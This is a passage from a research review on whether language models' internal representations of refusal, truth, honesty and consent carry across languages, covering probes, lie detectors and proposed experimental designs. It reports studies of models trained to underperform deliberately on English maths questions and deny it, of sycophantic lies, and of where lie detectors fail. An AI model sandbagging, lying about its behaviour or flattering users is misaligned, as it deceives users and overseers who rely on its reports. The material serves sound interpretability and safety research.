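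Some of the variation reflects real differences between models. With the same prompts, Swahili retained 27 percent of the English direction in Llama and −7 percent in Mistral. Aziz and colleagues found that Gemma refused 70 percent of harmful prompts in low-resource languages, while Qwen refused 29 percent. Claims about whether refusal is universal should therefore specify the model. All these results except those for LLaMA2-chat-70B come from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Much larger models trained on more text in these languages could behave differently.

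The remaining disagreement is largely between studies that measure how prompts change activations and studies that change the activations directly. A low cosine for Bashkir is compatible with a strong effect from the English refusal direction if the model has one refusal mechanism that Bashkir prompts don't reliably trigger. The model may fail to recognise the harm, or it may recognise the harm but fail to trigger refusal. Adding the refusal direction can't distinguish these failures because it bypasses both steps. Researchers could instead add the English harmfulness direction at the end of a Bashkir instruction, where Zhao and colleagues found it in English. If refusals rose, that would show that recognising harm can trigger refusal in Bashkir, so the original failure would more likely be that the model didn't recognise the harm.

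## Truth and honesty: what the tests have found

A study of "truth" or "honesty" may be testing whether a statement is true, whether the model knows the answer, or whether it is saying what it believes. For example, if a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the statement is false, but the model may or may not know that the capital is Canberra. If it does know, it is saying something it doesn't believe, perhaps because the user asked it to play a character. A model could represent one of these three things the same way across languages but not the others. The cross-lingual evidence is better for truth and knowledge, because most research on lying has used only English.

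### Whether a statement is true

Truth probes usually learn from simple statements, such as which country a city is in. They often fail when a statement contains "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this failure with two directions instead of one. They model an activation as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is an average, $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ reverses in negated ones.

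A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds roughly $t_G + t_P$, where $t_G$ is the general truth direction and $t_P$ is the direction that reverses under negation. In negated statements, true and false therefore differ along $t_G - t_P$. The dot product of these two vectors is $\lVert t_G \rVert^2 - \lVert t_P \rVert^2$, so if $t_P$ is longer than $t_G$, the probe gets negated statements backwards. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports this pattern. Probes for simple facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked the negated versions almost exactly backwards (an AUROC of about 0). The problem disappeared in the middle layers. An online summary of *Truth is Universal* gives the two-direction approach's accuracy on simple statements as 94 percent.

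Bürger and colleagues also tried English-trained probes on German. Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, describe this as a brief test that showed some transfer. German is an easy case, since it is closely related to English and common in training data. Xiao and colleagues translated true and false English statements on six topics into seven languages, including Spanish and Thai. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single axis separated true from false statements in all eight languages. They found this axis using truth labels from every language, so a probe trained only on English might not find it.

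*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* reports that probes for whether a sentence is negated transferred with high accuracy between most pairs of its four languages, so it is plausible that $t_P$ could be shared too. But translation can change how a sentence expresses negation. Of 49 Chinese examples that the study set aside, 44 used a negative prefix or an antonym. If a translator turns "not possible" into "impossible", a truth probe could fail on the new sentence even if both languages represent truth the same way.

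A high transfer score can also come from wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares published truth probes with classifiers given only the words. After training on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the word classifier scored 0.49 on statements about what Spanish words mean, while the activation probes scored 0.97, which is good evidence that the probes detect something beyond wording. But after training only on "larger than" statements and testing only on "smaller than" ones, the word classifier scored 0.00 and the probe for Llama-2-13B scored 0.07. Both had probably learned a shortcut, such as labelling a statement true when its first number is big.

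Switching from English to Thai removes most shared wording, so a word classifier's score should fall to about 0.5. Shortcuts that depend on meaning remain. If a probe has learned "the first number is big", and the model represents numbers similarly in both languages, the shortcut will transfer just as well as truth would.

### Whether the model recognises what it knows

Xiao and colleagues were mainly interested in the limits of a model's knowledge. Besides the true and false statements, they built two sets of questions. FreshQAParallel has questions with true and false premises in eight languages, including Khmer and Lao. For example, "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" has a true premise, and the same question about Google has a false one. SeaRefuse has questions about real and invented people, places and works in five languages. Each language's questions draw on their own sources, so they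 are not translations of one another.

The labels in these datasets record whether a question is answerable, regardless of what the model has learned. A question about when OpenAI released ChatGPT counts as answerable even if the model never learned the date. The premise questions therefore come close to testing truth, and SeaRefuse tests whether the model can detect that something exists.

The researchers trained a probe for each language at every layer, using the last token of the question, and tested each one on all the other languages. In Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was worst at layer 3 and best at layer 19 of 28. Even at layer 19, the English probe's accuracy on premise questions fell from 89 percent in English to 79 percent in Khmer, the hardest language to transfer to. In a separate comparison of ways to read the activations, last-token probes averaged 86.8 percent in their own language and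 84.0 percent in others.

The model made little use of this information when it replied. The chat version of Qwen2.5-7B correctly handled only 8 percent of false-premise questions in Khmer and 31 percent in English. A hint that the premise might be false raised these figures to 12 and 42 percent. The hint helped much more in Vietnamese, where it raised the score from 20 to 44 percent.

A mean shift recovered some of the lost accuracy. Xiao and colleagues calculated the language averages for it from the premise questions, and also tried calculating them from SeaRefuse. These are the accuracies, in percent, for English, Thai and Chinese:

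| Layer | No shift | Averages from the same task | Averages from SeaRefuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53.1 | 75.6 | 72.0 |
| 5 | 66.3 | 78.9 | 77.9 |
| 17 | 85.3 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| 18 | 86.0 | 86.5 | 86.6 |

This is fairly strong evidence of a shared direction, because a mean shift only corrects the probe's threshold and adds no information about which premises are false. The probe must therefore already have been ranking questions in the other languages well above chance at layer 4. At layers 17 and 18, the threshold needed little correction.

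### What the linear projection learned

A mean shift left a gap between languages, and a linear projection nearly closed it. Xiao and colleagues fitted the projection by least squares on translated questions, then used it to map activations from the target language into the probe's language before applying the probe. They conclude that the projection captured geometric relationships between the languages and did not overfit to particular questions.

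The test questions were new, so the map can't have memorised them. But the algebra suggests that it learned to tell true premises from false ones, which was possible because it was fitted to questions from the same task.

Let the columns of $E$ and $K$ be the English and Khmer activations for the training questions. The map from Khmer to English is $W = EK^{+}$, where $K^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $K$, which takes the place of an inverse when a matrix doesn't have one. If $w$ is the English probe's direction, its score for a new Khmer activation $k$, leaving out the threshold, is

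$$w \cdot (Wk) = (w^\top E)\,K^{+}k = s^\top K^{+}k$$

where $s$ lists the English probe's scores for the English training questions. The same formula describes a linear regression trained directly on the Khmer activations, with $s$ as the values to predict. The English activations matter only through $s$. Since the English probe learned from these same questions, $s$ should be close to a list of the correct labels.

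For example, suppose two Khmer training questions have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first has a true premise and the second a false one, and the English probe scores their translations 1 and −1. A new Khmer question at (0.9, 0.2) then gets a score of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, regardless of where the translations' English activations are in the space.

The projection therefore amounts to training a new Khmer probe, with labels supplied through the translations. Its success shows that a linear probe can read the information from Khmer activations, but is almost no evidence that the model represents the information the same way in English and Khmer.

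One result from Qwen2.5-14B is at most weak evidence against this explanation. The best accuracy for Thai (88.3 percent) came from a Chinese probe after projection, not from Thai's own probe. This could be because a good probe's graded scores can be more useful for training than yes-or-no labels. The figure was also the best from many combinations of layer and language, and picking the best favours combinations that did well by chance.

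Researchers could check this by pairing each Khmer question with a random English question that shares only its label, then fitting the map again. If accuracy hardly changes, the labels alone are enough to fit the map.

A map between the two languages' activations would be a real test of whether they represent false premises the same way if it were fitted on neutral text, such as translated recipes or travel advice, because the English probe's scores on that text are not labels for false premises. If the English probe could still sort Khmer questions using such a map, false premises would have to relate to ordinary content in a similar way in both languages. The test would need far more translated pairs than FreshQAParallel offers, since that dataset has fewer questions than Qwen2.5-7B has numbers per activation.

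### Which languages transfer best

Xiao and colleagues found that probes trained on low-resource languages transferred best and that probes trained on high-resource languages transferred poorly to low-resource ones. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that their value concepts transferred mostly from high-resource to low-resource languages.

The two studies measured transfer differently. Xiao and colleagues compared a probe's accuracy in a new language with its accuracy in its own. Xu and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of the new language's own direction. The same scores can support both conclusions. Suppose these were the accuracies for English and Khmer:

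| | Tested on English | Tested on Khmer |
|---|---|---|
| English probe | 89 | 79 |
| Khmer probe | 82 | 78 |

Khmer transfers better if each probe's score in the other language is compared with its score in its own, because the Khmer probe gains 4 points in English while the English probe loses 10 points in Khmer. English transfers better if each probe is compared with the other language's own probe. The English probe beats the Khmer probe in Khmer, while the Khmer probe scores 7 points below the English probe in English. Only the English probe's two scores come from the study, but the example shows why neither claim means much without the full table.

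After projection, the Khmer probe did better on other languages than on Khmer. Xiao and colleagues suggest that projecting English activations into the Khmer space removes noise. The number of dimensions needed to cover 95 percent of the variance in the English activations fell from 116 to 87. However, projecting Khmer activations into the English space also reduced this number, from 103 to 97. A simpler explanation, based on the algebra above, is that projecting English activations and applying the Khmer probe is much like training a probe on English activations, which separate the questions better to begin with.

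The pattern may also depend on the concept. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) tested probes that detect whether a sentence is grammatical. Probes trained on English transferred to six other languages, including Russian and Japanese, but probes trained on other languages transferred less well. The paper suggests this could be because the training data contains so much English.

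### Lies told on instruction

In *Rift*, Nyoma (2026) trained a probe only on English examples of Qwen2.5-1.5B lying and answering honestly about capital cities. The probe then separated lies from honest answers in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German with an AUROC of 1.0. In the honest condition, the model got a plain question. In the lying condition, it had to stay in character in a fiction game where a wrong answer counted as correct.

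Nyoma trained the probe on each activation's cosine similarities to the activations for 48 neutral English prompts, not on the raw activations. The lying prompts were longer, so Nyoma also padded the honest ones with neutral filler, which raised their average length from 42.8 to 72.9 tokens. The AUC stayed at 1.0 in every language.

The prompts are equal in length, but only the lying prompts set up a fiction game. A model that can process Russian should also detect the game in Russian, and a probe that detects fiction rather than lying would then score perfectly. Nyoma acknowledges this problem in the English tests, where a probe trained on lies about geography also scored 1.0 on science and history.

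Another of Nyoma's experiments makes it unlikely that the probe had learned only the exact template. Nyoma trained probes on the fiction game and tested them on a bluffing game, and also did the reverse. The average AUC was 0.873 within a model family and 0.821 across families. But in the bluffing game, too, the model is told to mislead someone, and Nyoma didn't combine the change of game with a change of language.

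Steering also failed. Adding the lying direction never produced a plausible false answer in eight attempts, and removing it never restored a truthful answer in another eight. Adding it made the model uncertain or made it tell incoherent stories, which again suggests that the direction is related to fiction. The perfect score is good evidence that a small model represents this kind of instructed role-play similarly in five well-resourced languages, but it is still unclear whether the model represents dishonesty similarly.

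### What English lie detectors respond to

Research on English lie detectors shows that the prompt can matter a lot. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,916 responses from three models. Each model answered factual questions as a normal assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. The researchers first tested probes on answers in their original settings, where the character's prompt always came with a false answer. They then put both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt, so that the prompt no longer indicated whether an answer was true or false.

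Three more tests each targeted a cue that often accompanies truth. The first made false answers more likely than true ones by showing the model examples in which false answers earned points. The second gave the model a character who privately held a false belief. In the third, only the false answer followed the instructions. For instance, the model was told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe had to prefer the correct "(13)" to "[11]".

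These are the AUROCs for some of the probes in Llama-3.3-70B. A score near 0 means that the probe got the answers backwards.

| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Private belief | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
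| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| The researchers' new training set | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each of the eight earlier probes failed at least one of the three cue tests. The new probe passed all three, partly because its training data included correct answers that went against an instruction. But a probe can pass these tests and still fail another. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three cues, yet scored only 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt.

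Nyoma's cross-lingual test is like the tests in the "original prompts" column, where a high score can be misleading. A better version would put the true and false answers after the same fiction instruction in each language. If the English probe still separated true answers from false ones in Russian, the fiction instruction alone couldn't explain the result.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues say a model playing a flat-earther lies whenever it contradicts what the default assistant believes. For one of their datasets, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that the user would expect false statements, and labelled its true statements as lies. If a model in that role called Sydney the capital of Australia, it would be lying under the first definition and honest under the second. A cross-lingual study has to choose one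 definition and use it in every language.

Even when the definition is fixed, models may not represent honesty as a single direction. Ying and colleagues trained probes on five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics), and each probe worked well on the other four. But the probes did little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55, on both the dataset with reversed expectations and sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a general direction existed, but probes trained on one kind had missed it.

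In Llama-70B, truth probes detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 before chat training and 0.62 after it. Since developers do most of this training in English, the model's representations of sycophantic lies and other lies might differ more in English than in Swahili. Running the probes in both languages, before and after chat training, would test this.

When used to steer Llama-8B, directions for specific kinds of truth slightly increased the model's preference for correct answers over incorrect ones, while the general direction slightly reduced that preference. A truth direction that detects falsehoods in many languages might therefore still be a poor way to make the model more truthful in those languages.

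A probe's performance also depends on the wording of the instructions used to train it. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions that told the model to be honest or deceptive, along with the facts, tokens and layer. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and the layer for 2.7 percent. The standard probe scored 0.984 when the model had been told to lie, but 0.374 when it lied under pressure about facts it knew. A probe trained on instructions about dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697 in the second case.

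If researchers translate the instructions into Thai and choose a word for "deceptive" that is closer to "fraudulent", the Thai and English directions could differ because of the wording, as two English directions do. To check for this, researchers could translate the instructions in several ways and see whether the Thai directions differ from one another as much as they differ from the English one.

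Von Klinski, Ying and Natarajan and their colleagues all worked with English prompts. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) also used mostly English prompts in *Did you lie?*. They tested lie detectors on models told to lie and on models they had trained to hide a behaviour. The three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on instructed lies, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on trained ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly cleared, so guessing gives 0.5.

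Part of this drop came from badly placed thresholds. One activation probe fell from 0.85 to 0.52 in balanced accuracy, but only from 0.91 to 0.75 in AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. A change of language can shift scores in the same way, so cross-lingual tests of lie detectors should report both measures.

Two of the models trained by Cooney and colleagues would suit a cross-lingual test. They deliberately do badly at maths questions asked in English, perform normally in other languages, and deny this when asked. Researchers could ask them about this behaviour using Thai, confirm that they still deny it, and see whether a probe trained on English detects the lie. This test would be closer to the dishonesty that worries safety researchers than a fiction game is.

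### Truthful answers outside English

Behavioural tests show whether a model's answers are true, but they don't show whether a false answer comes from ignorance or dishonesty. TruthfulQA is a set of 817 English questions, such as what happens if you cut an earthworm in half, that invite answers based on common misconceptions. In *Truth Knows No Language* (2025), Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues had professionals translate the set into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. They tested 12 open models and concluded that the gaps in truthfulness between languages were smaller than expected.

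That conclusion depends heavily on the models and scoring method used. The table shows average percentages, and "judge" means another language model graded the answers.

| Models and scoring | English | Spanish | Catalan | Galician | Basque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models, judge | 76.5 | 72.2 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 55.1 |
| Chat models, multiple choice | 57.7 | 57.5 | 57.1 | 58.2 | 51.7 |
| Base models, judge | 46.3 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 42.1 |
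| All models, judge | 61.4 | 61.9 | 59.6 | 60.6 | 48.6 |

Base models, which have had no chat training, often replied with something like "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as truthful. This may explain why they seem more truthful in Spanish, Catalan and Galician than in English. Chat models rarely gave such replies, so their results, which show a 21-point gap between English and Basque, are more informative. The judge agreed with human graders more than multiple choice did, so the nearly identical multiple-choice scores across languages are weak evidence of equal truthfulness.

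The gap also varied by model. Gemma-2-27B scored 84 percent in English and 73 percent in Basque, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 71 and 41 percent. Some base models seemed not to understand the Basque questions. When asked in Basque about cutting an earthworm in half, they all repeated the myth that it becomes two worms, which is a mistake rather than dishonesty if they learned the myth as fact.

Machine translation gave nearly the same average scores as professional translation, for example 56.1 and 55.1 percent for Basque. But about 100 answers received different grades in the two versions, often because of a synonym. Such differences matter for probes even when the averages barely change, because probes need a correct label for every example.

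*Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) uses a measure that would detect such changes between languages. Of the claims that a model judges correctly in English, it measures the share that the model also judges correctly in another language. If a model scored 70 percent in both English and Basque, this share could be from 57 to 100 percent, depending on how many claims the model judged correctly in both.

A model that gives more wrong answers in a language may still have an internal signal that they are wrong. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested this in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. In one example of a hallucination, a fluent but false answer, Llama-70B named the right county seat in English and German but invented one in Hindi. The researchers labelled each answer by whether it matched the reference answer, so their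 study comes closer than Xiao and colleagues' to testing whether a model has an internal signal of its own errors.

The four models were much less accurate in low-resource languages, but the drop in the hallucination detectors' accuracy was often several times smaller. This held when the researchers trained and tested a detector in the same language. Detectors trained only on English did poorly in the other languages, but adding examples from those languages to the training data narrowed the gap.

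This seems to conflict with the good transfer that Xiao and colleagues found, but Datta and colleagues read the final layer at the first token of the answer, where the model is about to produce a word in a particular language. Xiao and colleagues found that transfer peaked in the middle or upper-middle layers and fell again in the last layers. The conflict might disappear if Datta and colleagues read an earlier layer.

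Amharic is a harder case. *MultiHaluDet* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) tested a hallucination detector on machine-translated questions and answers. The answers came from other models or the datasets, so the study measured whether an answer was correct, not whether the model believed what it was saying. With Mistral-7B, the AUROC on one benchmark was 98.4 percent in English, 96.2 in French, 89.1 in Bangla and 78.5 in Amharic. The best competing method scored 62.3 in Amharic.

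Some signal clearly survives in Amharic, but this isn't strong evidence of transfer from English, because the paper doesn't specify whether the detector was trained only on English. Even if it was, the detector couldn't show that the languages share a truth direction, because it uses summary statistics for each layer, such as the activation's length and the spread of its values, which would stay the same if those values were reordered. Translation errors may also explain part of the drop, since native speakers checked the Bangla but the researchers checked the Amharic only by translating it back into English. A linear probe trained on English activations and tested on answers that Amharic speakers had verified would test transfer more directly.

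## Consent: how to design the test

No published study seems to have extracted a consent direction in one language and compared it with its counterpart in another. The closest cross-lingual work on consent, Basu, Kolari and Yu's *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025), tests models' replies. It put 100 "Consent & Autonomy" questions to five models in six languages, including Swahili. Many of the questions were disguised requests for help with manipulation, such as a play script that pressures someone into signing a contract. Models scored higher in Hindi and Swahili than in the better-resourced languages. Basu and colleagues suggest that the models reacted to harmful words in those two languages but were misled by the disguise in the others. If so, the higher scores don't reflect a better grasp of consent.

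*Same Values, Different Languages?* (2026) uses the right method, extracting directions for 12 Chinese social values and transferring them between six languages, but consent is not one of the 12. Neuronpedia, an online catalogue of features inside models, lists a feature in the small model GPT-2 that was automatically labelled "references to the concept of 'consent'". The feature makes the model more likely to produce the words "consent", "decree" and "authorizing". It could be tracking only the topic, in which case "she never consented" would activate it as well as "she consented".

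### Why consent is harder than harm

Whether someone consented depends on who agreed, to what, and with whom, whereas a broken arm is harmful however it came about. A patient who lets a dentist pull one tooth has not agreed to lose a second, or to let someone else pull the first.

According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, when competent adults consent, they permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. They must be capable of making their own decisions, agree voluntarily and understand what they are authorising. They can usually withdraw their consent later. Philosophers disagree about some of the conditions for valid consent. Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person doesn't understand everything that the other party should disclose.

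Ordinary speakers are more lenient about deception than most philosophers. Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, found that people often count agreement as consent even when a lie produced it. In one experiment, a customer bought something mainly to earn reward points. The clerk lied either about what the product was or about the points. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, repeated the experiment with eight language models playing invented Americans. These are the average ratings from 1 to 7:

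| | Lie about the product | Lie about the points |
|---|---|---|
| People: how much the lie mattered | 5.46 | 6.31 |
| People: was there consent? | 3.68 | 4.72 |
| Models: how much the lie mattered | 5.00 | 6.41 |
| Models: was there consent? | 2.08 | 2.42 |

People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer but left more of the consent intact, so their idea of consent is not just the reverse of their idea of harm. The models showed the same pattern, but the difference in their consent ratings was only a third as large, and they rated consent much lower overall.

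Most everyday examples don't separate the two so neatly. Suppose that 80 percent of a researcher's non-consensual examples end in harm, compared with 20 percent of the consensual ones. If consent shifts activations by a vector $c$ and harm shifts them by $d$, the difference in means is

$$v = c - 0.6\,d$$

If $c$ and $d$ are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 5, this "consent" direction has a cosine of about −0.95 with the harm direction. A near-perfect match between English and Swahili would then give almost no information about consent.

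A general moral signal could cause the same mistake. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained English probes for six moral themes, including care, fairness and loyalty. The probes' directions had an average cosine of 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports distinct directions for such themes. A consent direction probably contains some of this shared signal, which may reflect emotional charge as much as morality.

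It is also unclear whether one direction can capture consent. In *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026) studied a related concept, whether it is appropriate to share a piece of information. Their English prompts vary the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing. They argue that one direction is not enough because the one they extracted had an AUROC of 0.43 on an outside benchmark, while three directions together reached 0.77.

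This argument is weaker than it looks because the method, as described, removes the most obvious candidate direction, the difference in means, before the search begins. It takes the difference between the two prompts in each pair, subtracts the average difference, which is the difference in means, and looks for the main direction in what is left. The paper's linear probe, which also relies on a single direction, reached 0.84.

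The steering results are better evidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding any one of the three directions raised the share of replies that leaked private information from 24 percent to between 53 and 63 percent, while adding all three reduced it to 2.6 percent. The combined steering vector was also larger, which may explain part of the improvement. Still, a consent study should extract separate directions for capacity, pressure, understanding and withdrawal, and check how closely each aligns with the overall consent direction.

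### How languages divide the concept

Even English speakers don't all mean the same thing by "consent". *Informed Consent*, an encyclopedia article, cites American polls in which most physicians took informed consent to mean either a signed form or disclosing information, neither of which requires the patient to understand or choose anything.

Health researchers have found larger gaps between languages. *Preferences for onward health data use in the electronic age* reports that patients and providers interviewed in South Africa recognised *tetla* in Setswana, *tumellano* in Sesotho and *imvume* in isiXhosa and isiZulu more readily than the English "consent". They commonly understood the idea as "an agreement" or "giving permission". Agreement differs from permission, since two neighbours can agree that a tree is ugly without either permitting the other to cut it down. *Translating the consent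 form is the tip of the iceberg* describes women who misheard "consent" as "concern", and one who thought the form meant that the researchers were concerned to learn things from her. The researchers switched to "agree" or "permission".

Some differences go beyond vocabulary. In the Zambian study *Understanding the language barriers to translating informed consent documents*, translators working in Nyanja and Bemba said that some communities were less familiar with consent as an individual's decision. Exact translation doesn't solve this problem. In *Linguistic and Cultural Challenges in Communication and Translation*, one interviewee said that an ethics board had trouble accepting forms translated exactly from English because they didn't convey the intended meaning.

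Legal traditions also distinguish kinds of consent. The German Civil Code, for instance, uses *Einwilligung* for approval given before a transaction and *Genehmigung* for approval given afterwards. Someone translating "he consented" literally into German has to choose between them or use a broader word.

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, measured such differences for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They scored each word by its relational similarity, calculated over its 100 nearest neighbours. Words for numbers, units of time and close relatives aligned best, at 0.49 to 0.84. "Dog" scored 0.37, "sad" 0.32 and "branch" 0.12. Words aligned better between languages whose speakers had more similar cultures, even after allowing for geography and shared history.

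The paper's main text gives no score for "consent", and its findings aren't enough to guess one confidently. Thompson and colleagues found no significant link between how concrete a word is and how well it aligns, but *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (2023) reports that abstract meanings vary more across languages. The scores also correlate only weakly (0.33) with human ratings of Dutch and English translation pairs.

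In one study, comparing English with English, using embeddings from two different collections of text, gave an average alignment of only 0.53. A consent study needs the same kind of baseline, from two groups of English writers working independently. If the consent directions from the two groups' texts have a cosine of 0.7, an English–Swahili cosine of 0.65 is about as high as we could expect.

### The two-by-two set

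To keep consent apart from harm, each situation should appear in four versions, combining agreement or refusal with a mild or harmful result. For example:

| Act | Agreed | Refused | Mild result | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A surgeon removes a mole during another operation | The patient had asked her to | The patient had told her to leave it | The skin heals in a week | An infection damages a nerve |
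| A boxer punches a man at the gym | The man had offered to spar | The man had refused to spar | He has a red cheek | He has a broken jaw |
| A woman posts a colleague's photograph | The colleague had told her to go ahead | The colleague had told her to keep it private | Few people see it | The colleague loses his job |
| A clinic gives a patient's phone number to a pharmacy | The patient had said yes | The patient had said no | He gets one text message | A thief uses it to empty his account |

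Let $m_{AM}$ be the average activation for prompts with agreement and a mild result, $m_{RH}$ the average for refusal and a harmful result, and so on. The two directions are

$$v_{\text{consent}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{AM} - m_{RM}) + (m_{AH} - m_{RH})\big]$$

$$v_{\text{harm}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(m_{AH} - m_{AM}) + (m_{RH} - m_{RM})\big]$$

Each difference in the first formula compares prompts with the same result, so the effect of the result cancels out. If the two differences point in very different directions, the model represents consent to a harmless act differently from consent to a harmful one, and researchers should compare each one across languages separately.

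This design separates consent from damage but not from wrongness, because refusal makes all four acts worse. A second set should therefore include wrongful acts with consent, such as a team doctor injecting a willing cyclist with a banned drug, and acceptable acts without consent, such as emergency surgery on an unconscious crash victim. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2021), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, found that people can regard consent as valid even when they think the act is morally wrong.

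A third set should test whether the model has the relation right, using prompts with nearly the same words:

- **Person:** Amina lets Juma post Amina's photograph, or Amina lets Juma post Neema's.
- **Act:** a patient agrees to a knee operation and has one, or agrees to a knee operation and has a hip operation.
- **Order:** a patient refuses on Monday and agrees on Tuesday, or agrees on Monday and refuses on Tuesday. The surgeon operates on Wednesday.

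A direction that only detects words for agreement would give both versions similar scores. Some prompts should also show agreement without stating it, such as when a patient rolls up a sleeve for an injection, and some refusals should contain no negative words.

It is better to base the labels mainly on the facts of each scenario, confirmed by native speakers, than on the model's own answers. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) studies a similar confusion between two concepts, and groups prompts by the model's answers to capture how the model classifies them. Using that as the main method would be risky here because, if the model confuses consent with harm, the direction computed from its answers will include the same confusion.

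### Languages, writers and raters

English, German, Chinese and Swahili would be a good choice for this test. German is closely related to English and has plenty of training text, but its legal vocabulary divides approval differently. Chinese and Swahili are both unrelated to English, and Swahili has far less training text than the other three. A mismatch only in Swahili would suggest too little training, while a mismatch in both Chinese and Swahili would suggest that distance from English matters. If German differed only when approval came after the act, the more likely explanation would be a difference in meaning.

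Native speakers should write the prompts from a list of facts in their own language, without seeing an English version. The consent study can follow *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026), in which native writers produced 100 sentiment pairs per language, covering 25 topics. To measure reliability, that study splits the pairs into halves and keeps all pairs on a topic in the same half, so that shared topics can't make the halves look more alike. With 25 situations for each of the four acts, the consent study would have 400 main prompts per language.

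Prompts about personal data need extra care in Swahili. Odhiambo and Mars (2018), in *Patients' understanding of telemedicine terms required for informed consent*, note that many African languages lack words for computing terms, and that patients may not understand the words that do exist. So a prompt such as "The clinic gave his phone number to a pharmacy" is safer than "The clinic processed his data".

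A separate group of native speakers, perhaps 30 for each prompt, should then answer four questions. Did the person say yes? Did that give the other person the right to act? How badly off was the person afterwards? How wrong was the act? None of these questions uses the word "consent", so the study doesn't depend on translating it perfectly. Each rater should see only one version of a situation, because comparing versions would reveal what the study is about.

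*Lying Without Saying Something False?* (Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) examines whether Russian and English speakers think a person can lie without saying something they believe to be false. A consent study can likewise change one condition at a time, such as pressure or deception, and see whether speakers of each language change their answer about whether someone consented.

### Pass marks set in advance

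The neutral map for consent needs different sentences from the neutral map for harm, because sentences about recipes and furniture rarely involve one person deciding what another may do. Sentences about who told, asked or gave something to whom would be closer to the consent sentences, as long as they contain no permissions, promises or refusals.

Before extracting anything, researchers should also fix the layer, the token position and what counts as success. The exact thresholds are a matter of judgement, but these would be reasonable:

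1. In each language, consent directions from two halves of the situations have a cosine of at least 0.7.
2. In each language, agreement changes the score on the consent direction at least three times as much as the result does.
3. In each language, the direction separates the person, act and order pairs with an AUROC of at least 0.8.
4. The cosine between two languages' consent directions, corrected for noise, is at least 0.2 higher than the cosine between consent in one language and harm, fairness or promise-keeping in the other. Researchers report this with and without the neutral map.

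If any of the first three comparisons fails in a language, the study has not found a consent direction there, and the fourth comparison is of little use. If one fails in English, the study has no English concept to look for in the other languages.

Steering can then test whether the direction affects the model's judgement. Adding the direction should make the model more likely to say that the surgeon may operate, without changing its answer about whether the operation will hurt. The model should also answer the reversed question, whether the surgeon must stop. If the model becomes more likely to say yes to both, the direction is just pushing it towards "yes".

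### Three outcomes in invented numbers

Suppose a researcher skips the two-by-two set and extracts directions only from acts that were agreed to and ended well, and acts that were refused and ended badly. The numbers below are invented. Each cell gives the English value, then the Swahili value, on a scale from 0 (no consent) to 10 (clear consent).

| | Shared concept | Shared harm signal | Real difference |
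|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the two directions | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Agreed, mild result | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 8, 8 |
| Agreed, harmful result | 7, 7 | 2, 2 | 7, 7 |
| Refused, mild result | 2, 2 | 7, 7 | 2, 2 |
| Refused, harmful result | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Effect of agreement | 6, 6 | 1, 1 | 6, 6 |
| Effect of a harmful result | −1, −1 | −6, −6 | −1, −1 |
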